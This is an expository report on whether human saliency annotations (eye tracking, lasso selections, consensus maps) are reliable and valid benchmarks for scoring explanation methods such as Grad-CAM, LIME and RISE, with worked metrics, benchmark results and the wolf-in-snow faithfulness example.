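# Reliability of human saliency annotations as benchmarks for scoring AI model explanations

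## Human saliency maps and how they are used to score explanations

In research on explainable AI, a saliency map is a heat map that shows which parts of an image or text mattered. Algorithms produce saliency maps of a model by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. People also produce them, by looking at the same input, clicking on it, or drawing around the parts they think are important. In this report, an explanation map is a saliency map produced by an algorithm, and an explanation method is the algorithm itself (Grad-CAM and LIME are well-known examples). A human map is one person's saliency map, and a consensus map is the average of several people's maps for one input.

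Researchers often grade an explanation map by how closely it matches a consensus map. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", for example, an explanation map that highlights the dog's face scores well if the people who saw the photograph also picked out the face. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground truth, such as a human map. Some of those references use synthetic data in which the experimenter planted the relevant feature, so fewer than 119 use human maps.

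### How an algorithm makes an explanation map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter $k$ in the last such layer yields a coarse grid $A^k$, showing where in the picture its pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the model's score $y^c$ for a class $c$, such as "dog", and compute how much it would change if each cell of each grid changed slightly. Averaging those gradients over the $Z$ cells of a grid gives the filter a weight, and the weighted sum of the grids is the map:

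$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence for the class. For VGG, a standard network at the time, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the picture.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't need gradients. It divides an image into "superpixels" (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out a random selection, runs the model on the altered image, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were present, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient in the linear model is its importance. For text,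 LIME uses words instead of superpixels.

Grad-CAM and LIME can produce rather different maps for the same model. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) applied both methods to the same classifier and the same photographs of cats and dogs. Grad-CAM produced smooth blobs, while LIME produced chunky, pixelated patches. An explanation map is therefore an estimate, and it can misrepresent a model that has no faults.

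### How people make human maps

Eye tracking requires the least effort from the viewer. A camera records the fixations, the points where the eyes pause. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of 300 photographs, each with the fixations of 39 observers who looked freely for two seconds. A person typically makes four to six fixations in that time, so there is little data from any one observer. In other datasets, viewers are given a task. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) scores explanation maps using several datasets, including MexCulture, in which participants looked at historical buildings to name the architectural style.

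Eye-tracking studies require a laboratory, so several groups have used the mouse instead. Participants see a blurred image and sharpen parts of it. In BubbleView, each click reveals a small circular area of the clear image. In VQA-HAT, as Mohseni and colleagues describe it, people sharpened regions until they could answer a question about the image. SALICON, which has maps for 20,000 images, also uses mouse pointing, on the premise that pointing and gaze express the same perception.

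A more direct approach is to ask people what matters. Mohseni and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to lasso the areas of an image that explain the target object. Ten people annotated each image. For text, workers selected the words and phrases that explain, for example, why a film review is positive. The researchers then trimmed every lasso to the exact outline of the object to correct for unsteady drawing. This would also have removed context that an annotator marked deliberately, such as the rails under a train, so an explanation map can earn no credit for highlighting such context.

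In expert segmentation, a specialist outlines the whole object, such as a tumour, and everything inside the outline counts equally. Annotators using a lasso tool are more selective, and Mohseni and colleagues found that for living things they tended to select the face. Even so, across 100 cat and dog images, the scores of Grad-CAM maps against the outlines correlated at 0.90 with their scores against the annotators' consensus maps.

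All of these procedures are elicitation tasks, but they measure different things. Viewers who draw a lasso around a region are judging it relevant, whereas their fixations show where they looked, perhaps for no reason they could give.

### From several people to one map

With drawn regions or marked words, combining people is simple. If $h_i(p)$ is 1 when annotator $i$ marked pixel $p$ and 0 otherwise, the consensus map for $n$ annotators is the share who marked it:

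$$H(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(p)$$

Fixations need another step because each person produces only a handful of points, which almost never land on the same pixels as someone else's. Researchers pool the points and blur each one with a Gaussian, whose width they usually set to one degree of visual angle, or about 35 pixels in the 300-photograph set. This is roughly the size of the fovea, the part of the retina that sees sharply. The blur allows for error in the eye tracker and for uncertainty about how much the person took in around each point. Bylinskii and colleagues add that blurring helps to extrapolate the data when there are few observers, and that the blurred map can be read as an estimate of what infinitely many observers would have produced. However, the width of the blur is a free parameter, and changing it can noticeably change the scores.

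### The comparison scores

The four scores below have different origins. Bylinskii and colleagues explain that normalised scanpath saliency was designed to evaluate saliency models, which are programs that predict where people will look, and that Pearson correlation was borrowed from statistics for the same purpose. Researchers studying explanations later adopted saliency metrics. For example, *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses them to compare heat maps from two kinds of image classifier. Intersection over union is a general measure of how much two regions overlap. The pointing game was designed from the start for maps of neural networks. In what follows, $E$ is the explanation map, $H$ is the consensus map, and a bar denotes a map's mean.

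**Pearson correlation** compares the maps pixel by pixel:

$$r = \frac{\sum_p (E_p-\bar E)(H_p-\bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (E_p-\bar E)^2\,\sum_p (H_p-\bar H)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and making either map uniformly brighter or raising its contrast leaves it unchanged.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** first turns each map into a region by keeping the pixels above some threshold. It then divides the area the regions share by the area they cover together:

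$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|E_\tau \cap H_\tau|}{|E_\tau \cup H_\tau|}$$

Here $E_\tau$ and $H_\tau$ are the regions left after applying thresholds that researchers must choose. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum when they drew boxes around objects. Mohseni and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by scoring with the mean absolute difference between the two maps.

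**The pointing game** looks only at the single highest point of the explanation map. In the original version, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a point inside the annotated object, or within 15 pixels of it, is a hit, and the score is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

averaged over object categories. A consensus map can serve as the target once a threshold has turned it into a region. The same paper reports a useful baseline: always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one standard photograph collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, where the best method reached 85.1%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre scored only 27.7%.

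**Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** uses the raw fixations $x_1,\dots,x_M$. It rescales the explanation map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{E(x_m)-\bar E}{\sigma_E}$$

A map unrelated to gaze would score 0 on average, and a score of 1 means that the map's values where people looked average one standard deviation above its overall mean. Not all papers compute the score this way. Ayyar and colleagues treat the highest-valued pixels of the blurred gaze map as the fixations.

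The choice of score can greatly change how an explanation method ranks. On 1,000 SALICON images, Ayyar and colleagues compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. AttnLRP came second on Pearson correlation, at 0.673 against 0.676 for the leader, but last on NSS, at −0.053. They attribute the low NSS values on this dataset to its images containing several objects. Even so, I would not rank these methods on either score alone.

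### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a dog on grass is divided into nine patches. Three annotators, A, B and C, mark the patches that they think show the animal is a dog. An explanation method assigns each patch a value for the classifier's output "dog".

| Patch | A | B | C | Consensus | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (ear) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
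| Top centre (face) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Middle left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Middle centre (chest) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Middle right (back) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Bottom centre (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

The consensus map has mean 0.26 and the explanation map 0.30. Multiplying the paired deviations from those means and adding them up gives 0.60. The squared deviations sum to 1.06 for the consensus map and 0.90 for the explanation map, so

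$$r = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{1.06 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.61$$

The IoU compares the patches that at least two annotators marked (face and chest) with the patches where the explanation map reaches half its maximum (face, chest and the bottom-centre grass). The regions share two patches and cover three together, so the IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. With the same model, map and annotators, using the 15% threshold expands the explanation region to five patches and lowers the IoU to 2/5, or 0.4.

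### Reliability, validity and the two questions

Suppose the researcher had recruited only one annotator. The explanation's correlation would be 0.76 with A's map, 0.67 with B's, and exactly 0 with C's. This is a problem of **reliability**, which is the share of the variation in a measurement that would recur if somebody repeated it. A consensus map is reliable to the extent that a fresh group of annotators doing the same task would produce much the same map. Three annotators are clearly too few in a case like this. The first question is how many would be enough, and there is a statistical method for answering it.

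**Validity** is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is used to measure, and a perfectly repeatable map can lack it. Even if a thousand annotators agreed to the pixel on where the dog's face is, whether their map was a good standard would depend on what the score is for. The literature distinguishes two properties of an explanation that a score might measure. **Plausibility** is how well an explanation map matches what people regard as good reasons. **Faithfulness**, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the map reflects what the model used. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the two need not go together, since an odd-looking map may mean either that the explanation method failed or that it accurately reflected an odd model.

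In the example, the explanation map gave 0.6 to a patch of grass that no annotator marked. If it had given the patch 0, the correlation would have been 0.79 instead of 0.61. The correlation falls by the same amount whether the classifier relied on the grass or ignored it. This may be acceptable to someone who wants explanations that people find reasonable, but it may not be to someone who wants to find out what the classifier relied on.

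Researchers disagree about what these scores measure. Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark is not meant to measure fidelity to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues classify comparison with a ground-truth dataset under both plausibility and fidelity, though that group includes synthetic datasets, for which the case for fidelity is easier to make. So even if enough people have contributed to make a consensus map stable, the second question is what the map is a standard of, and adding annotators cannot answer it.

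## The case for human consensus maps as a benchmark

People who score explanations against consensus maps argue that a heat map is useful only if its reader can understand it and learn something about the classifier from it. Mohseni and colleagues call human understanding the ultimate goal of explanation research and conclude that evaluation has to involve people. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) adds that an explanation can follow the model's reasoning accurately and still be unintelligible to its users, who then can't act on it.

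An ordinary photograph also has no known correct explanation to compare a map against, because a classifier produces a score for each class and millions of intermediate numbers, but no list of reasons. Researchers can test an explanation map indirectly by hiding the regions it ranks highest and checking whether the model's score falls. However, they then have to choose what replaces the hidden pixels, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that different fillings often lead to different interpretations. A consensus map avoids that choice because making one doesn't require altering the image or running the model.

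A consensus map is also reusable. If researchers ask people to rate heat maps, they may need new ratings for every new explanation method, and participants can't unlearn what they saw in the last round. Mohseni and colleagues argue that a stored consensus map avoids both problems, since it can score methods invented after the annotators finished their work.

One person's map is a poor standard, but averaging maps from several people reduces the effect of individual differences. Suppose that each annotator's map is a common pattern plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are independent and equally variable. Averaging $n$ maps then divides the variance of the personal part by $n$, so ten annotators cut it to a tenth. Whether that is enough depends on how much people differ, which has to be measured. Averaging does not remove habits that everyone shares, such as looking at faces.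 Defenders of consensus maps can argue that this matters little, since the people who will read the explanations have the same habits.

The argument also depends on the empirical premise that classifiers rely on regions related to the ones people use. If they didn't, an accurate explanation map would score no better than a random one. In 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, Langlois and colleagues found that the parts of an image that models select overlap on average with the parts that people select. A given model can still differ from people on a given image, and critics object that people may mark what the model ignores. Mohseni and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that the explanation maps are already faithful. On that assumption, a low score usefully shows that the classifier's evidence differs from a person's, but somebody must first establish the maps' faithfulness by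 other means.

### Do consensus maps predict which explanations people accept?

If a consensus map can represent the users of an explanation, scores against it should correlate with users' opinions. Mohseni and colleagues tested this in 2021. Their benchmark covers 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. For each photograph, they overlaid the ten annotators' selections to make a greyscale mask. This mask can give a cat's face more weight than its back, whereas a plain segmentation mask weights the whole animal equally.

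The researchers took Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and recruited 200 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each heat map explained the classification. To make generous and harsh raters comparable, they subtracted each participant's average from that person's ratings, then correlated the results with the benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.43 for scores based on the ten-person masks and 0.27 for those based on segmentation masks. Squaring these correlations shows that the ten-person scores account for about 18% of the variation in ratings and the segmentation scores for about 7%. Even with the ten-person masks, which did better, most of the variation came from other sources, including noise in the ratings.

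Some of it came from the raters' preferences. They penalized heat maps that missed part of the animal more than ones that spilled into the background. No rater gave any map less than 3, even though several scored under 0.3 out of 1 against both kinds of mask. Mohseni and colleagues also collected ratings of LIME maps for the same photographs and classifier. Participants rated these lower than the Grad-CAM maps, and the fitted slope between ratings and benchmark error was −0.43 for LIME against −0.61 for Grad-CAM. The slopes should have been similar if people had judged both methods the same way. LIME's blocky appearance probably explains the difference.

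Mohseni and colleagues treat such preferences as biases, and hence as a reason to trust a fixed benchmark over ratings. This is fair if the aim is to measure whether an explanation highlights the right region. But a benchmark meant to predict what users will accept ought to account for their dislike of blocky maps, and a consensus map contains no information about that.

Kazmierczak and colleagues gathered opinions on a much larger scale for PASTA, a benchmark they published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. It holds 633,000 ratings of 20 explanation methods on 1,000 images. Using a five-point scale, five annotators answered six questions about each explanation, such as whether they trusted it and whether it was easy to understand. The ratings came from only 24 people, all based in India and aged 19 to 37.

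Fifteen of the annotators did an extra task similar to making a human map. They wrote down why they put an image in its class and drew boxes around the parts that helped them decide. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared each person's expectations with their ratings and concluded that annotators tend to favour explanations that match their own expectations. The evidence comes from concept-based explanations, which list features such as "wheel" or "beak" instead of showing a heat map. Ratings were slightly higher when the listed features shared more wording with the annotator's own text. One of the questions asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the class, so some correlation on that question is expected.

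Heat maps showed no such pattern. The weight inside an annotator's own box was not related to that annotator's ratings, while the total weight, the weight outside the box and the spread of the map all were to some extent. This is evidence against the idea that drawn regions predict acceptance, but the test is crude because a map that is bright everywhere has plenty of weight inside any box. The result therefore doesn't overturn the correlation of 0.43 from the earlier experiment.

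### Whose maps should count

Mohseni and colleagues used crowd workers with a good record on the platform and weighted them equally. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI*, considered hand-marked regions too subjective and used an eye tracker instead. They first tested whether the viewer's task affects eye movements. Twenty viewers looked freely at 160 photographs for five seconds each. In a second session, they saw the same photographs with class labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted. Their eye movements were more focused during the explanation task, by more than one standard deviation. Yang and colleagues therefore built their human saliency benchmark, HSB, from the explanation task alone, after adding 42 viewers for a total of 62.

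A clustering algorithm sorted the 62 viewers into an "explorative" group, whose gaze ranged widely over the object, and a "focused" group, whose gaze stayed on a few features. Two data scientists graded the viewers' typed explanations, and viewers with more explorative gaze tended to write better ones, with a correlation of 0.48 after controlling for English proficiency. HSB keeps only the explorative group's fixations, which come from 47 of the 62 viewers, judging by the degrees of freedom in the published tests.

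An average of all 62 would include the focused viewers as a legitimate part of the human response, but HSB treats their gaze as a worse way to do the task. That may be right, since a benchmark for good explanations might reasonably rely on people who explain well. But a viewer who describes more features has to look at more of them, so the correlation could partly reflect how thorough the explanations were. The selection also depends on two graders' opinions of written text, and another pair might have kept different people.

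In medicine, expertise makes it easier to choose whose annotations to use as the reference. In CheXlocalize, a benchmark of chest X-rays, two board-certified radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings independently, and the researchers scored these outlines against the reference just as they scored the explanation maps. The three radiologists' scores show how well another expert does, which is a more realistic target than a perfect score. Their best average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. A method that reached 0.7 on that finding would be almost as good as a radiologist, even though the maximum is 1.

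*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight datasets annotated by several kinds of people. Five people marked the relevant regions in photographs for two of the tasks, telling men from women and telling natural scenes from urban ones. For lung scans, the reference contains the nodules that at least half of the radiologists (up to four) marked. A medical student outlined the pancreatic tumours, and a radiologist reviewed and refined the outlines. Security inspectors supplied boxes around prohibited items in X-rays of luggage. The annotations for the action dataset come from ACT-X, an earlier collection of visual and textual explanations of what people are doing.

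For the remaining two datasets, of pets and common objects, nobody marked reasons. Zhang and colleagues use the outline of the animal or object as a proxy, reasoning that a person who had to justify the label "dog" would point to the dog. Mohseni and colleagues' results lend this some support, since scores against outlines correlated closely with scores against annotators' maps. But in the same experiment the outlines were worse at predicting users' ratings, so the proxy probably loses some of what makes human maps attractive.

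### How the explanation methods scored

The researchers compared seven explanation methods on CheXlocalize, using the convolutional network DenseNet121. All seven were significantly worse at locating findings than the three radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average IoU was 24% below the radiologists', and its average score on a version of the pointing game was 29% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one might expect, since its heatmap is a 14 × 14 grid stretched over a large X-ray.

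Grad-CAM did beat the radiologists' IoU on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), and its score on consolidation was more than double theirs. The reason is probably disagreement among the radiologists more than any strength of Grad-CAM. When a hazy region has unclear edges, two competent experts can draw rather different outlines, and a coarse blob may happen to overlap better with one expert's outline than the other expert's does. Without the second group of radiologists, nobody would have known that the reference was so imprecise for these findings.

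Zhang and colleagues ran six methods on each of their eight datasets, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score drops. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. The table shows IoU followed by the pointing-game score for four of the methods on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

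| Dataset and task | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI (man or woman) | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Environment-XAI (natural or urban) | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Disease-XAI (lung nodule) | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Cancer-XAI (pancreatic tumour) | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.25 |

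RISE had the highest IoU on five of the eight datasets with this network. Integrated Gradients came first or second on IoU for the two sets of photographs, but had the lowest pointing-game score of all six methods on every dataset in the table. Its maps tend to scatter importance over many separate pixels, so the highest-scoring pixel can easily miss the marked region even if many others fall inside it.

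Grad-CAM was the best of the seven methods on chest X-rays, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it had the lowest IoU of the six on both medical datasets, with both of the convolutional networks they tried. (They praise Grad-CAM on medical images in their discussion, but their table shows the reverse.) The two benchmarks differ in their images, networks, thresholds and rival methods, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a ranking from one dataset may not carry over to another. A defender of consensus maps could reasonably argue that this favors benchmarks like Saliency-Bench, which make the variation visible, over reliance on a single set of cat and dog images.

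Zhang and colleagues also scored the attention map of a vision transformer, which shows how strongly the network weights each patch of the image. On five of the eight datasets, it had a higher IoU than any of the six methods achieved on either convolutional network. They attribute this to the transformer's ability to use context from the whole image. But both the network and the explanation method changed, so we can't tell from the score whether the transformer relies on regions closer to the human ones or attention is a better way of drawing the map.

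### Replacing the annotators with a model

Eye tracking is slow, and 160 photographs make a small benchmark. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the human saliency imitator (HSI), to predict where a person would look when explaining a given label. They built it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and trained it first on the large SALICON collection and then on HSB. On photographs they held out from the HSB training, its maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ones. Without the HSB training, the correlation was 0.73, which is further evidence that free viewing and explaining produce different maps.

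They then used HSI in place of people to rank three explanation methods, without any human looking at the photographs. They generated HSI maps for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and measured the mean absolute difference between these maps and those of each method. RISE was closest, with a difference of 0.44, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.70 and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly picks out edges, at 0.89.

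A correlation of 0.88 sounds high, but it allows a lot of slack. Suppose that for some image the imitator's map correlates at $a$ with the human map, and an explanation map correlates at $b$ with the imitator's. The explanation's correlation with the human map, $c$, can then be anywhere in the range

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.88$ and $b = 0.6$, $c$ can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.91. If the imitator's errors were unrelated to the explanation map, $c$ would be near the middle, at about 0.53, and over many images most of the remaining noise would cancel out.

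Systematic errors are more worrying, because they push the score in the same direction on every image. Yang and colleagues observe that HSI's maps are smooth and tend to favour the centre of the picture. The more HSI exaggerates these tendencies, the more it will favour explanation methods that share them, and using a million photographs would not correct the bias. Real gaze maps are also smooth, because researchers blur them, so the published ranking could still be correct. Somebody would have to collect human maps for a sample of the new photographs to find out.

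The imitator also reflects the limits of its training data. It was trained only on data from the explorative viewers, so its maps exclude the focused ones too. Its human explanation data covered 20 classes, in photographs with one category of foreground object, but it was then applied to 1,000 classes. For the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues had no gaze data for specific labels, so they assigned a fixation to an object whenever it fell inside the object's outline, which assumes that people explain a label by looking at the object itself. And because CLIP is a neural network, the regions it highlights may resemble those highlighted by the models under test more than a person's would.

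It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.88 and 1 comes from the imitator's errors, because Yang and colleagues don't report how well the maps of half their viewers predict those of the other half. If that figure were about 0.9, the imitator would be nearly as good as a second group of people, but if it were 0.98, the imitator's maps would be missing a good deal of human signal.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained an imitator, but it predicts ratings instead of maps. They measured its agreement with the most common human rating using a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On the question about consistency with the annotator's own explanation, the best version scored 0.47, compared with 0.85 for a single annotator. The human score is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's vote helps decide the most common rating.

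The two imitators can be roughly checked against each other. Kazmierczak and colleagues scored the same three methods with PASTA's imitator and describe the resulting ranking as consistent with HSI's. The predicted ratings were 3.15 for Grad-CAM, 3.11 for RISE and 1.85 for guided backpropagation. Both imitators ranked guided backpropagation last, but HSI ranked RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM, while PASTA's imitator ranked it very slightly behind. With only three methods compared, agreement on the worst one is weak support for either imitator.

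### Plausibility as a goal in its own right

Most of the results so far concern plausibility, and some researchers would defend that focus. Ayyar and colleagues argued in 2025 that the literature concentrates on faithfulness, which is not enough on its own because a map can pass every masking test and still not help a human reader. They consider plausibility equally important, and hold that an explanation that is not strictly faithful may still give users valuable insights. They report both in their own experiments. On photographs of Mexican buildings, for which they had gaze data, the class-specific version of their method scored best on every measure of plausibility and faithfulness.

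PASTA gives a further reason to measure plausibility separately. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the human ratings with several measures of faithfulness, and the largest correlation was 0.11. They infer that the two kinds of evaluation are complementary, because people can judge whether an explanation is useful to them but can't see inside the model to judge whether it is accurate. If so, a benchmark that measured only faithfulness would miss nearly everything the annotators cared about.

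A stronger claim is that plausibility should come first. On this view, an explanation has to be understandable to be worth anything, and an understandable one may be useful even if it is only roughly accurate. Plausibility would then be a requirement, and faithfulness would be used to choose among the explanations that meet it. This seems sensible when the user mainly wants help seeing something, as when a trainee radiologist wants to know where the nodule is and other tests have already shown that the classifier is reliable. It works badly when the user is looking for the classifier's mistakes, because a plausible map of a faulty model can hide the fault. Mohseni and colleagues themselves cite work in which misleading explanations significantly increased users' trust.

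An experiment by Kazmierczak and colleagues shows what happens at the extreme. Ordinary RISE weights each random mask by the class score that the model gives to the masked image, $S_{\text{class}}$. They mixed in the rating that their imitator predicted people would give, $S_{\text{PASTA}}$:

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain RISE. With some weight on predicted approval, the maps located objects slightly better in the examples Kazmierczak and colleagues inspected. At $\lambda = 1$ the class score drops out, and the maps began to highlight spurious regions and leave out others. This may be partly because the imitator predicts human approval only moderately well. But a perfect imitator would not have solved the main problem. As Kazmierczak and colleagues point out, a map that optimises only for human preference neglects what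 the model does, so it may not be a useful explanation of the model.

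## The case that human maps cannot show what a model used

The people who make human maps usually know nothing about the classifier being tested, so critics of consensus maps argue that the maps can't show what it used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this argument about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but it applies equally to images. They hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't supply the correct answers for a test of faithfulness. An annotator who marks a dog's face is recording how a person would recognise a dog, so an explanation map scores well by matching what people expect the model to use.

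Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the program reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to question it. They accept measuring plausibility but object when researchers report the result as faithfulness.

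### Four possible situations

Four cases are possible, because a classifier may or may not rely on the region that people mark, and an explanation map may or may not be faithful to the classifier.

| What the classifier relies on | Explanation map | Score against the human map |
|---|---|---|
| The human region | Faithful | High |
| The human region | Unfaithful | Usually low |
| Another region | Faithful | Low |
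| Another region | Unfaithful | High if the map happens to fall on the human region, otherwise low |

A developer therefore can't tell from a low score whether to replace the explanation method or keep it and retrain the classifier. A high score is ambiguous too, because an unfaithful map can hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the same four combinations and conclude that someone who relies on visual plausibility will be right in only one of them, where the classifier and the explanation are both sound.

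Comparisons between explanation methods have the same problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even if one method finds the annotated objects better than another, the classifier may have used other parts of the image, in which case the lower-scoring method might explain it better.

Unlike the classifiers in the table, real classifiers may use only part of the region that humans marked. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, gives the example of a classifier that needs only a person's face. A map of the face is a reasonable explanation, but it has a low IoU with a box around the whole body, even though it is a hit in the pointing game. Some low scores therefore come from the choice of metric rather than a fault in the classifier or the explanation.

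### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that relied on the wrong region. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

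Suppose that a photograph of a wolf in the snow is divided into nine patches. The annotators mark the four patches that contain the animal, while the classifier uses three patches of snow. One explanation map highlights exactly those three patches of snow, and another highlights the four patches of wolf. Their scores are

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{snow map}} = \frac{0}{7} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{wolf map}} = \frac{4}{4} = 1$$

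The snow map shows exactly what the classifier used but gets the lowest possible score, while the wolf map gets the highest even though the classifier used none of the patches it highlights. A researcher who used this benchmark to choose an explanation method would pick the one that doesn't show the classifier's reliance on snow.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't make a human map show what the model used. Let $q$ be the share of the population that would mark a given patch. As the number of annotators $n$ grows, the consensus value for the patch converges to $q$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. But $q$ doesn't depend on the classifier. If nobody thinks snow identifies a wolf, the snow map scores 0 regardless of the number of annotators.

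Adding annotators makes the human region more reliable but can lower the score of the faithful snow map. Suppose that 30% of people would mark a patch of snow, and that a patch counts as part of the human region if most annotators mark it. With three annotators, there is a 22% chance that at least two mark the patch, which would earn the snow map some credit. With 25 annotators, the chance that at least 13 mark it is below 2%.

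People can miss what a classifier is using even when asked about it directly. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The ten included a husky in the snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. When asked how the algorithm told the animals apart, only 12 students mentioned the snow, so a majority vote would have missed it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

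The explanations were useful because they showed many of the students something they hadn't noticed, and for that same reason the explanations would have scored lower on a benchmark built from the students' earlier expectations. A faithful map that surprises its reader is probably more useful than one that doesn't. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and claims that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong, since a random map is also implausible.

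*LIMEtree* (2020) gives a good reason to distrust LIME's map of the husky photograph in the wolf example. If LIME hides each patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, hidden snow becomes off-white and still looks like snow. Filling the hidden patches with black produced a different explanation. But the evidence that the classifier relied on snow doesn't depend on the map, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose training photographs that would teach it to rely on snow and then saw it do so on new ones.

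### How much a score says about faithfulness

The wolf example is extreme because the human region and the classifier's region don't overlap at all. When the regions partly overlap, we can calculate how much a score against a human map reveals about faithfulness. Let $E$ be the explanation map, $H$ the human map, and $M$ a map of what the model used. The correlation $r_{EM}$ measures faithfulness, but the benchmark provides only $r_{EH}$.

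Rescale each map so that its mean is 0 and its squared values add up to 1. The correlation between two maps is then the sum of their products, patch by patch. Now split $E$ and $M$ each into a part proportional to $H$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $H$:

$$E = r_{EH}\,H + \sqrt{1-r_{EH}^2}\;U, \qquad M = r_{MH}\,H + \sqrt{1-r_{MH}^2}\;V$$

Multiplying the two expressions together and adding up over the patches gives

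$$r_{EM} = r_{EH}\,r_{MH} + \sqrt{(1-r_{EH}^2)(1-r_{MH}^2)}\;r_{UV}$$

$r_{UV}$ is a correlation, so it can range from −1 to 1. Setting it to −1 and 1 gives the lowest and highest possible $r_{EM}$. The same bound limits what a gaze imitator's correlation of 0.88 can guarantee.

| Explanation and human map, $r_{EH}$ | Model and human map, $r_{MH}$ | Lowest possible $r_{EM}$ | Highest possible $r_{EM}$ |
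|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

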